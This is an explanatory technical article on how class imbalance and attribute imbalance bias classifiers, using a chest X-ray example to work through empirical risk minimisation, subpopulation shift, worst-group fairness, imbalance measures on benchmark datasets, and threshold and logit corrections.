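# Attribute imbalance and class imbalance: how under-represented groups bias a classifier

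## Attributes, labels and groups in a classifier's data

A classifier is a program that learns from examples people have already sorted to assign each input to one of a fixed set of categories. These examples are rarely spread evenly. Some categories may have far fewer examples than others, which is called class imbalance. There may also be attribute imbalance, where some kinds of example are scarce whatever their category. Either imbalance can make a classifier much worse on the rare cases than its overall accuracy suggests, though in different ways.

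A hospital might have 10,000 chest X-rays for training a classifier to detect signs of a lung disease. In one version of this dataset, 9,800 images show men and 200 show women, and half the patients of each sex have the disease. In another version, there are as many men as women, but only 200 of the 10,000 patients are ill.

| | Archive with few women | Archive with little disease |
|---|---|---|
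| Men with the disease | 4,900 | 100 |
| Men without it | 4,900 | 4,900 |
| Women with the disease | 100 | 100 |
| Women without it | 100 | 4,900 |

Each archive has a minority of 2%. In the archive where disease is rare, a classifier that labels every image "healthy" is right 98% of the time but finds nobody who is ill. In the archive with few women, giving every image the same label is right only half the time, because half the patients of each sex are ill. But the classifier may learn to read men's X-rays well and women's poorly. If it were right for 90% of the men and 50% of the women, its overall accuracy would be 89.2%, and few people would suspect a problem from that figure alone.

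### Groups and cells

The label y, or class, is what the classifier has to predict, here diseased or healthy. An attribute a is any other property of an example, such as the patient's sex or the make of the scanner. An attribute group is all the examples that share an attribute value, whatever their label, such as the 200 women in the first archive. A cell is all the examples that share both an attribute value and a label, such as the 100 women with the disease. Two sexes and two labels make four cells, one for each row of the table.

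Published papers use "group" and "minority group" in different senses. In *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018) use "minority group" for an attribute group, such as the non-native speakers among the users of a speech recogniser. In *Mind the GAP*, Rudner, Zhang and colleagues (2024) use it for a cell, which is a combination of an attribute and a label. Their example comes from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs on which researchers train models to recognise blond hair. Women without blond hair make up 44% of the data, men without it 41%, blond women 14% and blond men 1%. The "minority group" is the blond men, but men as a whole are 42% of the data, so a reader who took the phrase to mean all men would greatly overestimate the group's size. *OxonFair* (2024), which describes a software toolkit for fairness, uses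 "group" in both senses within a single comparison. The toolkit's own method works with groups such as ethnicity or gender, while the rival method works with every combination of those groups and the labels.

The choice between attribute groups and cells affects which errors an evaluation can detect. An attribute group's error rate is an average over its cells, so it can hide a high error rate in one of them. In the archive with little disease, the program that answers "healthy" to everything is right about 98% of the men and 98% of the women. Its accuracy is the same for both attribute groups, but it is wrong about every patient in two of the four cells, diseased men and diseased women.

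### What ordinary training minimises

A loss function measures how far each prediction is from the true label, and ordinary training searches for the model with the lowest average loss over all the training examples. This is called empirical risk minimisation (ERM). "Risk" means expected loss, and "empirical" means that the average is taken over the available data, because the full distribution behind them is unknown.

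Write n for the number of training examples, n_g for the number that come from group g, and L_g for the average loss within that group. Sorting the sum by group gives

average loss = Σ_g (n_g / n) · L_g = Σ_g α_g · L_g

where α_g, the group's training share, is just its fraction of the examples. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, start from the same identity for the whole population that a model will serve, with each group's share of that population as its weight.

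In the archive with few women, the weights are 0.98 for men and 0.02 for women. If the loss is 0.30 on men and 0.60 on women, the average is 0.306. Halving the women's loss would lower the average to 0.300, and so would cutting the men's loss by about 2%. A change to the model that lowers the men's loss but raises the women's still lowers the average, as long as the women's loss rises by less than 49 times the amount the men's falls. The weights depend only on group size, so the 200 ill patients in the other archive also get 2% of the weight.

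Minority groups, as Hashimoto and colleagues put it, "contribute less to the training objective and thus tend to suffer higher loss". This is only a tendency, because a small weight hurts a group only if the model has to trade one group off against another. Asiaee and Aryan (2026) point out in *Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness* that if the same predictor is best for both groups, changing the weights does not move the optimum, and the only remaining concern is how precisely it can be estimated from the data.

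A cell's weight in the training loss does not fully explain a gap in accuracy between cells either. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a dataset called Waterbirds by placing photographs of birds on backgrounds of water or land. Only 56 of its 4,795 training images are in the smallest cell, waterbirds on land. A large network trained by ERM classified every training image correctly, leaving almost no training loss for the weights to act on. But it generalized poorly to new images from its worst cell, classifying 60.0% of them correctly, compared with 97.3% on average.

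### When the mix of groups changes

A classifier often goes to work among people who differ from those in its training data. Asiaee and Aryan give the example of a healthcare risk model that learns from academic medical centres, where a minority makes up 10% of the data, and then serves a region where the same minority makes up 30%. If each group looks just as it did before and only the proportions differ, the change is a subpopulation shift. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, a large comparison of training methods, express it as two mixtures of the same ingredients:

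P_train = Σ_g α_g · P_g

P_use = Σ_g β_g · P_g

P_g is the distribution of inputs and labels within group g, and it is the same in both lines. The deployment share β_g is the fraction of cases in deployment that belong to group g. The training shares α_g and the deployment shares β_g each sum to one.

If the healthcare model errs on 5% of the majority and 25% of the minority, its overall error rate is 7% on the training mixture and 11% in the region, even though its error rate on each group is unchanged. The increase of 4 percentage points equals the change in the minority's share, 0.2, multiplied by the 20-point gap between the groups' error rates. A bound in *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) extends this to any number of groups. The change in overall error depends on how far the shares move and how much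 the groups' risks differ, and whether it is a rise or a fall depends on whether the shares move towards harder or easier groups. If every group had the same error rate, changing the mixture would not change the overall rate.

The assumption that the P_g stay fixed is stronger for attribute groups than for cells. With attribute groups, the disease must be as common among women in the new region as it was among women in the archive. With cells, the rate of disease can change, and only the appearance of, say, a diseased woman's X-ray has to stay the same. Replacing the scanner would normally break the assumption in both cases, unless the scanner is one of the attributes that define the groups.

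Two older assumptions, label shift and covariate shift, are easy to confuse with this one. Under label shift, only the label frequencies change. In an example from *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018), pneumonia makes up 0.1% of the training data and becomes far more common during an outbreak, but a patient with pneumonia looks the same on an X-ray as before. Label shift is a subpopulation shift in which the groups are the classes. Under covariate shift, only the input frequencies change, so some kinds of X-ray become more common, but any given X-ray implies the same chance of disease.

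### The worst group

A designer who knows the deployment shares, from a census perhaps, can aim training at that mixture. Often nobody knows them. A cautious designer might then want the model whose loss is lowest under the least favourable mixture that could turn up:

minimise over models f: the maximum over all β of Σ_g β_g · L_g(f)

There are infinitely many possible mixtures, but the inner problem has a very simple answer. A weighted average cannot exceed the largest number in it, and it reaches that number when the number has all the weight. With error rates of 5% and 25%, every mixture gives an overall rate somewhere between the two, and the least favourable mixture is the one in which everybody belongs to the minority. Sagawa and colleagues make the same point in the language of linear programming: the expected loss is linear in the shares, so it peaks at a corner of the set of possible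 shares, where one group has a share of 1. The objective therefore becomes

minimise over models f: the maximum over groups g of L_g(f)

and the shares have dropped out of it altogether.

Worst-group training may prepare a classifier for a mixture of groups it will never meet. If each group is a combination of attribute and label, the least favourable mixture may consist entirely of diseased women, and a clinic that sees only diseased women is much harder to imagine than one that sees only women. Sagawa and colleagues considered only mixtures of known groups because a broader set of distributions can produce overly pessimistic models, tuned to implausible cases. Asiaee and Aryan recommend worst-group training when the designer is unsure of the deployment mixture, and minimising the average loss on that mixture when the designer knows it.

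Another argument for the objective doesn't depend on a forecast. A woman whose X-ray goes through the classifier faces the error rate for women, and her risk is no lower because women are only 2% of the data. Hashimoto and colleagues treat accuracy as a resource to share out and appeal to the philosopher John Rawls, whose difference principle calls for making the worst-off group as well off as possible. Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro (2020), in *Minimax Pareto Fairness*, turned the idea into a criterion for classifiers. They treat the risk of each sensitive group as a separate quantity to minimise, discard any classifier if another would lower one group's risk without raising any other group's, and pick the remaining classifier with the lowest risk for its worst-off group.

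When the groups are demographic, guarding against every mixture of them is the same objective as minimax fairness, as Yang and colleagues note. The one difference is that Martinez and colleagues also break ties. Two classifiers that both have a worst-group error of 25% are tied on the worst-group objective alone, even if one has lower error on every other group.

Minimax fairness also differs from the more familiar demand that groups have equal error rates. Diana, Gill and colleagues (2020), in *Minimax Group Fairness*, argue that equality may be achievable only by raising the error on the groups that are easier to predict, with no benefit to the harder ones. For example, a classifier that errs on 5% of men and 20% of women violates equality, but it is better for both groups than one that errs on 22% of each. They show that no group does worse under a minimax solution than under one that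 equalises the errors. Martinez and colleagues explicitly leave policymakers to decide whether such a gap, here 15 points, is acceptable in a public service.

### Three lines of work

The framework combines two lines of research that began with separate problems. Work on class imbalance defines groups by the label alone. Skin cancer diagnosis is a typical case, since benign lesions greatly outnumber malignant ones. Methods that resample the data to even out the classes go back at least to 2000. Work on algorithmic fairness defines groups by attributes such as sex or ethnicity, and it accelerated around 2018 with studies such as Gender Shades, an audit of face-analysis systems. The method of Martinez and colleagues already applies to both problems. It does not need the sensitive attribute once the classifier is in use, so classes can replace demographic groups, and the same procedure then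 reduces the error on the worst-performing class.

Robustness researchers came to the same mixtures by studying distribution shift, the general name for any difference between training data and the data met in use. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) describes "source component shift", in which data come from several sources whose contributions change between training and use. Its description follows a 2009 book on dataset shift edited by Joaquin Quiñonero-Candela and others. *Source Component Shift Adaptation via Offline Decomposition and Online Mixing Approach* (2025) still uses the term, defining it as a change over time in the weights of a mixture.

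Two benchmarks made "subpopulation shift" the common term but defined it differently. In *WILDS*, a collection of ten datasets with naturally occurring shifts, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) require every group in the test data to appear in training as well, though in different proportions, and usually judge a model by its worst group. In one of their examples, a model that identifies land use from satellite images was right 55.3% of the time in the Americas and 32.8% in Africa. In *BREEDS*, Santurkar, Tsipras and Madry (2021) use the term for groups that are missing from training entirely. A model might learn the class "dog" from poodles and terriers and then be tested on Dalmatians. The Dalmatians have α_g = 0 in the mixture notation, and reweighting the training data cannot help with a group that is not in it. Koh and colleagues call such cases domain generalisation, but acknowledge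 that the boundary blurs when a group is very rare in training.

Yang and colleagues (2023) brought the three literatures together by letting a group be defined by a label, an attribute or both. They then tested 20 training methods on the same 12 datasets, including methods for imbalanced classes and for robustness across subgroups. In *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) start from the premise that fairness and class imbalance are instances of one problem. They study how to divide the training data among groups so that the classifier performs well on all of them, and find that equal shares are only one of many good options.

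## What counts as attribute imbalance and what as class imbalance

Suppose the hospital's 10,000 chest X-rays come from two scanners, a fixed one in the radiology department and a portable one used at the bedside. The label is still healthy or ill, but the attribute is now the scanner. Each column of the table is one possible dataset of this size.

| | Balanced | Class imbalance | Attribute imbalance | Spurious correlation |
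|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy, fixed scanner | 2,500 | 4,500 | 4,500 | 4,500 |
| Healthy, portable scanner | 2,500 | 4,500 | 500 | 500 |
| Ill, fixed scanner | 2,500 | 500 | 4,500 | 500 |
| Ill, portable scanner | 2,500 | 500 | 500 | 4,500 |

The three unbalanced datasets each have two cells of 4,500 images and two of 500, in different arrangements. The class-imbalance column resembles the archive with little disease, and the attribute-imbalance column resembles the archive with few women, but the minorities make up 10% of the images instead of 2%. In the dataset with a spurious correlation, there are 5,000 images for each label and each scanner, but guessing the label from the scanner would be right 90% of the time.

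Yang and colleagues list the sizes of the largest and smallest cells for most datasets in their benchmark. All three unbalanced datasets here would have the same figures, 45% and 5%, so distinguishing them requires other measures.

### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy measures how evenly a variable spreads over its values. For the label it is

H(Y) = −Σ_y P(y) · log₂ P(y)

which is 0 if every image has the same label and 1 if two labels are equally common. For k values the maximum is log₂ k. Dividing by that maximum gives the normalised entropy, which is 1 for any even spread. A split of 9,000 to 1,000 gives −0.9 · log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 · log₂ 0.1 = 0.469, whether the variable is the label or the scanner.

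Mutual information measures how much the attribute reveals about the label:

I(A;Y) = H(A) + H(Y) − H(A,Y)

Here H(A,Y) is the entropy of the cells. If attribute and label are unrelated, H(A,Y) equals H(A) + H(Y), and the mutual information is 0. Yang and colleagues normalise the mutual information as 2 · I(A;Y) / (H(A) + H(Y)), which runs from 0 to 1. In the dataset with a spurious correlation, H(A) and H(Y) are both 1 and H(A,Y) is 1.469, so the mutual information is 0.531 both before and after normalising.

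| | Balanced | Class imbalance | Attribute imbalance | Spurious correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised entropy of the label | 1 | 0.469 | 1 | 1 |
| Normalised entropy of the attribute | 1 | 1 | 0.469 | 1 |
| Normalised mutual information | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.531 |

The correlation can be even stronger. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) gives the example of a training set that contains only red squares, yellow ellipses and blue hearts. Its normalised mutual information is 1, and the data don't show whether the labels refer to shape or colour.

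Real datasets usually fall somewhere between these types. Pan and colleagues describe a dataset by three numbers, which are the share of positive labels, the probability that the attribute matches the label among positives, and the same probability among negatives. If "ill" and "portable" are the positive values, the numbers for the first table are, in that order, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.5 for class imbalance, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.9 for the spurious correlation, and 0.5, 0.1 and 0.9 for attribute imbalance. Each number can vary independently, so a dataset can have every problem to some degree.

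### The attribute–class decomposition

Yang and colleagues treat an input x as a combination of core features x_core, which indicate the label in the same way in training and in use, and attributes a, whose distribution may change. Bayes' theorem gives the probability of a label:

P(y | x) = P(x | y) · P(y) / P(x)

Replacing x with the pair (x_core, a) allows both P(x | y) and P(x) to split in two:

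P(x_core, a | y) = P(x_core | y) · P(a | y, x_core)

P(x_core, a) = P(x_core) · P(a | x_core)

Substituting these gives three factors:

P(y | x) = [P(x_core | y) / P(x_core)] · [P(a | y, x_core) / P(a | x_core)] · P(y)

The core term, P(x_core | y) / P(x_core), measures how strongly the core features point to the label. The class term, P(y), is how common the label is. The attribute term considers only examples with these core features, and divides how often the attribute occurs among those with this label by how often it occurs among all of them. A value above 1 means the attribute counts as evidence for the label.

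If an X-ray's core features are equally typical of ill and healthy patients, the core term is 1. We also assume that the scanner is unrelated to the core features among patients with the same label. In the dataset with a spurious correlation, 90% of ill patients but only 50% of all patients have a portable X-ray. If this X-ray is portable, the attribute term for "ill" is 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8 and the class term is 0.5, so the probability of illness is 1 · 1.8 · 0.5 = 0.9. In the dataset with class imbalance, the attribute term is 1 and the class term is 0.1, so the probability is 1 · 1 · 0.1 = 0.1.

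An image has many attributes besides the scanner. Yang and colleagues extend the formula to them by multiplying together one such ratio for each attribute, which requires the attributes to be independent. Their independence is often doubtful because, for example, the patients who need a bedside X-ray may also be older.

They then define four basic types of shift, each as a condition that holds in training but not in the test data:

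- Spurious correlation: some attribute value is much more common with a given label than overall, P(a | y, x_core) ≫ P(a | x_core). In the test data the two are equal.
- Attribute imbalance: one attribute value is much more common than another with the same label and core features, P(a | y, x_core) ≫ P(a′ | y, x_core). In the test data they are equally common, and the definition assumes no class imbalance.
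- Class imbalance: one label is much more common than another, P(y) ≫ P(y′). In the test data they are equally common.
- Attribute generalisation: some attribute values never occur in training, P(a | y, x_core) = 0, but do occur in the test data. The definition leaves the label frequencies open.

Attribute generalisation is the extreme case of attribute imbalance, in which an attribute value appears in the test set but not in training. This would happen if the hospital bought its portable scanner only after training. If only one value is left in training, normalised entropy is undefined, because the formula divides 0 by log₂ 1, which is also 0. Yang and colleagues instead record whether the test set contains any group that is absent from training. Their version of NICO++ has 60 classes of object photographed in six contexts, such as grass or water. They removed from training every combination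 of class and context with fewer than 75 images. A context missing for one class still appears with others, so the training set lacks some combinations but still includes every context.

### Rarity alone leaves the attribute term at 1

According to Yang and colleagues, attribute imbalance lowers the classifier's confidence on examples with the rare attribute value. Their formula does not support this if the attribute is independent of the label given the core features. In the dataset with attribute imbalance, 90% of ill patients have a fixed-scanner image, but so do 90% of all patients. The attribute term is therefore 0.9 / 0.9 = 1 for the fixed scanner and 0.1 / 0.1 = 1 for the portable one. With a split of 95% to 5%, both terms would still be 1. Their definition of attribute imbalance compares only the numerators, but the prediction depends on the ratios, and a rare value has a small denominator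 too.

The paper makes the same point when it calls attributes that are independent of the label "benign" and says that only attributes that depend on the label drive the attribute term. Yet its summary of the four types says that the term is much larger for the common value than for the rare one, and that confidence is higher as a result. This cannot be true for every label at once. For any given core features, the probabilities of "ill" and "healthy" must add up to 1 on each scanner. If "ill" is less probable on the portable scanner than on the fixed one, "healthy" must be more probable there, and the scanner is then related to the label.

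An earlier version of the decomposition avoids this difficulty because its example links feather color to the label from the start. Tang, Tao and colleagues (2022), in *Invariant Feature Learning for Generalized Long-Tailed Classification*, consider doves with white or brown feathers. If brown feathers are rarer among doves than in other classes, a brown dove gets a lower probability of being a dove than a white dove does. This is correct, but the reason is the comparison with other classes, not the scarcity of brown doves as such. In a similar example from Zhou, Wu and Yang (2025), in *Class and Attribute-Aware Logit Adjustment for Generalized Long-Tail Learning*, doves are mostly white and crows mostly dark, and the classifier often mistakes dark doves for crows. If 90% of doves were white and 90% of crows dark, this example would match the spurious-correlation column of the X-ray table,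 apart from any difference in the number of doves and crows.

*A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* (Wiles, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) had already made a cleaner separation by splitting the joint distribution of attribute and label into P(a) and P(y | a). In its terms, "low-data drift" changes only P(a), and "unseen data shift" is the special case where some attribute values have no training examples. A spurious correlation changes only P(y | a). The X-ray datasets fit this scheme. Attribute imbalance changes the scanners' shares from 50% each to 90% and 10%, but half the patients on each scanner are still ill. The spurious correlation keeps the scanners' shares equal and changes the rate of illness to 10% on one scanner and 90% on the other.

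A rare attribute can still be harmful. The formula gives the exact probabilities in the training distribution, but a real classifier has to estimate them from limited data, and 1,000 portable images may be too few.

### Most benchmark datasets mix the types

Yang and colleagues computed these measures for the training data of ten of their datasets and marked which types of shift each one contains. The table covers seven of these datasets. NMI stands for normalised mutual information, and the entropies are normalised.

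| Dataset and task | Largest and smallest cell | Attribute entropy | Label entropy | NMI | Types marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds: type of bird | 73.0%, 1.2% | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.67 | spurious, attribute, class |
| CelebA: blond hair | 44.0%, 0.9% | 0.98 | 0.61 | 0.11 | spurious, class |
| MetaShift: cat or dog | 34.7%, 8.6% | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.13 | spurious |
| MultiNLI: relation between two sentences | 32.7%, 0.7% | 0.37 | 0.99 | 0.04 | attribute |
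| CivilComments: toxic comments | 21.1%, 0.7% | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.02 | attribute, class |
| MIMIC-CXR: any finding on a chest X-ray | 22.6%, 2.6% | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.01 | attribute |
| CXRMultisite: pneumonia | 88.5%, 0.2% | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.13 | spurious, attribute, class |

The marks are partly a matter of judgement. NICO++, with a label entropy of 0.98, is marked as having class imbalance, but MIMIC-CXR is not, even though its labels are slightly less even, with an entropy of 0.97. No single cut-off on label entropy would give both results.

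Waterbirds has a class imbalance, an attribute imbalance and a correlation between class and attribute, though Sagawa and colleagues set out to create only the correlation. They placed 95% of the waterbirds on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. Only 23% of the training images show waterbirds, and since nearly every landbird is on land, only 26% of the backgrounds are water. The attribute imbalance is thus a by-product of the class imbalance and the correlation.

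The test data do not meet all the definitions either. By Rudner and colleagues' counts, each type of bird in the Waterbirds test set appears equally often on both backgrounds, but 78% of the birds are landbirds, so the class frequencies hardly differ from those in training. Class imbalance still affects the benchmark's results because worst-group accuracy and adjusted accuracy ignore how large each cell is.

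MultiNLI is the most disputed case. It consists of pairs of sentences, and the classifier must decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The attribute is whether the second sentence contains "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing". About 7% of the training pairs have such a word, which is a severe attribute imbalance, and Yang and colleagues list the dataset as a case of attribute imbalance. So do Ghaznavi, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation*. But Sagawa and colleagues chose it as an example of spurious correlation, and *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) still uses it as one. Yang and colleagues also call negation the "spurious attribute" in their appendix.

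The cell counts support both descriptions. Of the training pairs with a negation word, 76% are contradictions, compared with 30% of the pairs without one. A classifier could exploit that difference. The normalised mutual information is only 0.04 because it averages over all the pairs, and 93% of them have no negation word.

The measure has the same weakness on CXRMultisite. In that dataset, 90% of the pneumonia patients come from one hospital and 90% of the healthy patients from another, the same proportions as in the spurious-correlation column of the X-ray table. That column scores 0.531, but CXRMultisite scores only 0.13 because fewer than 2% of its patients have pneumonia. Yang and colleagues also report Cramér's V, a measure of association that runs from 0 to 1. MultiNLI scores 0.25 on it, not far below CelebA's 0.31, although only CelebA is marked as having a spurious correlation. They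 add that none of these measures accounts for how easily a model can detect the attribute in the input, and a model cannot exploit a correlation with an attribute it cannot detect.

MultiNLI also lacks the change between training and test data that both definitions require. Sagawa and colleagues pooled the available examples and split them at random, so negation words are about as common in the test set as in the training set, and almost as strongly linked with contradiction. Researchers introduce a shift only when they score the results by the worst cell.

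### Imbalance within each class

Researchers who study long-tailed recognition, where a few classes have many images and many classes have few, use "attribute imbalance" more broadly. Tang and colleagues apply it to any uneven mix of attributes within a class. An attribute can be anything that varies between images of the same class, such as colour, posture, lighting or background. They say this imbalance causes both lower accuracy on rare kinds of example and spurious correlations. In one of their examples, tractors usually appear in fields, so the classifier is more likely to mistake a harvester in a field for a tractor.

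Zhou and colleagues formalise this usage. Work on long-tailed recognition had usually assumed label shift, in which P(y) changes but P(x | y) does not. Zhou and colleagues use the term attribute imbalance when P(x | y) changes as well. Relative to a balanced test set, this definition covers both the attribute-imbalance and the spurious-correlation columns of the X-ray table. In both datasets, each class has 4,500 images from one scanner and 500 from the other, so the normalised entropy of the attribute within a class is 0.469. To tell the datasets apart, one has to compare the classes and check whether the same scanner is rare in both.

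To study the two kinds of imbalance together, Tang and colleagues proposed a task called generalised long-tailed classification, with three pairs of training and test sets:

| What changes | Training data | Test data |
|---|---|---|
| Classes only | uneven classes and attributes | even classes, attributes as in training |
| Attributes only | even classes, uneven attributes | even classes and attributes |
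| Both | uneven classes and attributes | even classes and attributes |

Few datasets record every attribute, and there are far too many combinations of attributes to balance them all. For ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, a trained model therefore sorted the images of each class into clusters of similar appearance, and the balanced test set took equal numbers of images from each cluster. Because each class was clustered separately, a cluster of dog photographs has no counterpart among the cats. The clusters can show that some kinds of dog picture are rare, but not whether the same kinds are also rare for cats, so they cannot separate attribute imbalance in the narrow sense from a spurious correlation.

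*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Causal Logit Perturbation* (2025) reports that every method it tested did worse when both classes and attributes changed than when only the classes did, and concludes that attribute imbalance is the harder problem. The comparison doesn't establish this, because both conditions include the class imbalance. The drop shows the effect of adding the attribute shift, which could be smaller than the effect of the class imbalance itself.

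Sometimes nobody knows which examples form the minority. *On the Comparison of Optimizers for Imbalanced Learning* (2026) treats this as the more challenging case. The labels are balanced, but each class contains a rare visual type that no label identifies, so counting the labels would not reveal the imbalance.

### Rare combinations of attributes

An image can be unusual in several ways at once. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Attribute Imbalance in Vision Datasets*, described images by 20 attributes, such as colour, material and shape, with more than 300 possible values. They assigned the values with CLIP, a model that places images and text in a common space where they can be compared. Within each class, they ranked each attribute's values from most to least frequent. An image's scarcity score is the sum of its 20 ranks, so a high score means many of its values are unusual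 for its class.

Across 12 datasets, two standard image classifiers were generally more accurate on images with common attribute values. But images with a rare value of a single attribute did not consistently have low accuracy. The paper suggests this is because an object in a rare colour may still have a common shape. Accuracy did fall steadily as the combined scarcity score rose. These results fit the algebra above, in which rarity alone need not affect a prediction. They are not a clean test of it, because images that are odd in many respects may be hard to recognise for other reasons.

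Despite its name, the score depends on how rare each attribute value is on its own, not on how rare the combination is. Suppose half the dogs in a class are black and half are white, and half the photographs are taken indoors and half outdoors. All four values are common, so a photograph of a black dog outdoors gets a low score, even if the dataset has only five such photographs.

### Minorities missing from part of the input space

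Class imbalance can also be worse in some regions of the data than in others. Hosseininasab and Shugan (2026), in *Learning Under Localized Minority Imbalance*, give the example of bankruptcy records. Small firms that fail often disappear from the records while the survivors remain, so bankruptcy looks rarer among small firms than it is.

Their definition rests on the chance that a case gets into the data at all. Let π_1(x) be that probability for a minority-class case with features x, and π_0(x) the same for the majority class. Then

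observed odds of the minority class at x = true odds at x · π_1(x) / π_0(x)

In ordinary class imbalance the ratio is the same everywhere. Under localised minority imbalance it depends on x.

Suppose that each of the hospital's scanners has 4,500 healthy and 4,500 ill patients. If the archive keeps all the healthy patients but only 500 ill ones from each scanner, the result is the class-imbalance column of the X-ray table, and the odds of illness fall from 1:1 to 1:9 on both scanners. If it instead keeps 900 ill patients from the fixed scanner and 100 from the portable one, the totals are still 9,000 healthy and 1,000 ill, and the label entropy is still 0.469, but the odds are now 1:5 on the fixed scanner and 1:45 on the portable one. Multiplying the odds by 9 would recover the true odds of 1:1 in the first archive. In the second, it would give odds of 9:5 on the fixed scanner, which is too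 high, and 1:5 on the portable one, which is too low.

Cell counts would reveal the second pattern here, because the scanner is recorded and has only two values, but they would not reveal its cause. Illness might really be rare among patients who have portable X-rays, in which case nothing is missing from the archive. Hosseininasab and Shugan prove that the observed data alone cannot separate the true probabilities from the distortion, so finding the cause requires outside knowledge of how the hospital collected its images. If patients are missing, testing on a random part of the same archive doesn't help, because they are missing from that part too. Hosseininasab and Shugan recommend a test set without that gap, which a hospital could build by, for example, following up patients whose outcomes it never recorded.

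## How a rare class and a rare attribute each move the decision boundary

With unlimited training data and a flexible enough model, ERM finds the best classifier for the mixture of cases in the training set. Estimation error disappears, so any remaining harm comes from the mixture.

Suppose the hospital's software reduces each X-ray to a single number x, which measures the shadow on the lungs. Among healthy patients x has a normal distribution with mean −1 and standard deviation 1. Among ill patients the mean is +1 and the standard deviation is the same. The two curves overlap, so every rule makes some errors. The rule with the fewest errors picks the more probable label at each x. Bayes' theorem gives the odds:

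odds of illness at x = [p(x | ill) / p(x | healthy)] · [P(ill) / P(healthy)]

The first factor is the likelihood ratio, which for these two curves equals e^(2x). The second factor depends only on how common the disease is. The classifier should answer "ill" when the odds exceed 1, which happens when x is above the threshold

t = ½ · ln(P(healthy) / P(ill))

If half the patients are ill, the decision boundary t is 0 and the classifier correctly classifies 84.1% of each class. If 10% are ill, t rises to ln(9)/2 ≈ 1.10.

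| | Half ill, threshold 0 | 10% ill, threshold 1.10 | 10% ill, threshold 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill patients classified correctly | 84.1% | 46.1% | 84.1% |
| Healthy patients classified correctly | 84.1% | 98.2% | 84.1% |
| Overall accuracy | 84.1% | 93.0% | 84.1% |
| Average of the two classes | 84.1% | 72.1% | 84.1% |
| Patients called ill who are ill | 84.1% | 74.1% | 37.1% |

The classifier in the middle column misses more than half of the ill patients, yet no other classifier makes fewer errors on this population. Moving its threshold back to 0 would raise the overall error rate from 7.0% to 15.9%. This classifier is the wrong choice only if the disease is more common where the hospital uses it, if the metric counts both classes equally, or if missing an ill patient is worse than wrongly flagging a healthy one.

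### How much the prior matters depends on the overlap

Bandolo Essomba and Fokoué (2026), in *A Theoretical and Empirical Taxonomy of Imbalance in Binary Classification*, work out this effect for normal distributions in general. Let d be the distance between the class means in standard deviations, and r the number of common cases per rare one. If the amount of data plays no part, their formulas reduce to

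accuracy on the rare class = Φ(d/2 − ln(r)/d)

accuracy on the common class = Φ(d/2 + ln(r)/d)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The X-ray example has d = 2. With d = 1, going from 50:50 to 90:10 cuts accuracy on the rare class from 69.1% to 4.5%. With d = 4 it falls only from 97.7% to 92.7%, because most images then give strong enough evidence to outweigh the prior.

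Some of the paper's conclusions do not follow from its formulas. In the X-ray example, the formulas show the best classifier's total error falling from 15.9% to 7.0% as imbalance increases, but the paper says that total error rises. The average of the two classes' error rates does rise, from 15.9% to 27.9%. The paper also claims that the classifier assigns every case to the common class once ln(r) exceeds d²/2, a threshold it calls "catastrophic". For d = 2, this threshold is a ratio of 7.4 to 1, at which the formula gives 50% accuracy on the rare class. At 9 to 1, the classifier still detects 46% of the ill patients.

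Their full formulas also multiply d by the square root of the number of training examples per feature. This factor grows without bound as training data is added, so the predicted errors shrink to zero however much the classes overlap. The error of the best possible classifier does not depend on sample size.

Bandolo Essomba and Fokoué tested the theory on a balanced genomic dataset by removing more and more of one class. For logistic regression and similar models, accuracy on that class fell from between 75% and 80% to nearly zero when the other class outnumbered it 20 to 1. If the classes were normally distributed, the threshold shift alone would leave accuracy between 6% and 17%, so it could explain most of the drop but probably not all. Random forests, which combine many decision trees, lost accuracy more slowly and still found some rare cases at 100 to 1.

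### Undoing the shift

The likelihood ratio compares how ill and healthy patients look, so it does not change when the disease becomes more common. *Online Bayesian Imbalanced Learning with Bregman-Calibrated Deep Networks* makes this the basis of a two-stage method: estimate the ratio once, then combine it with the class frequencies at the place of use. The 2026 paper also includes costs in the decision rule. If correct decisions cost nothing, the classifier should answer "ill" when

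likelihood ratio > (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss) · (P(healthy) / P(ill))

When the classes are split 90:10, weighting a miss nine times as heavily as a false alarm makes the right-hand side equal to 1 and returns the threshold to x = 0. Scoring a classifier by the average of its class accuracies applies the same relative weights.

A trained model usually outputs a probability instead of a likelihood ratio, so the correction is a change in the probability threshold. The model trained on 90:10 data gives a 10% probability of illness at x = 0, so flagging every patient above 10% instead of 50% reproduces the balanced classifier exactly. *Correcting Class Imbalance in Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Tabular Classification* (2026) applies such a threshold change to models that take a table of labelled examples as context and use it to predict labels for new rows.

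With more than two classes, it is easier to correct the scores. A neural network typically computes a score for each label, called a logit, and converts the logits to probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their sum. Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2020), in *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment*, subtract the logarithm of each label's training frequency:

adjusted logit of y = logit of y − ln P_train(y)

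This removes the prior from the prediction, so the classifier picks the label under which the input is most likely. They prove that this rule minimises the average of the class error rates when the model's probabilities are correct. They trace earlier threshold corrections for two classes back to 1996.

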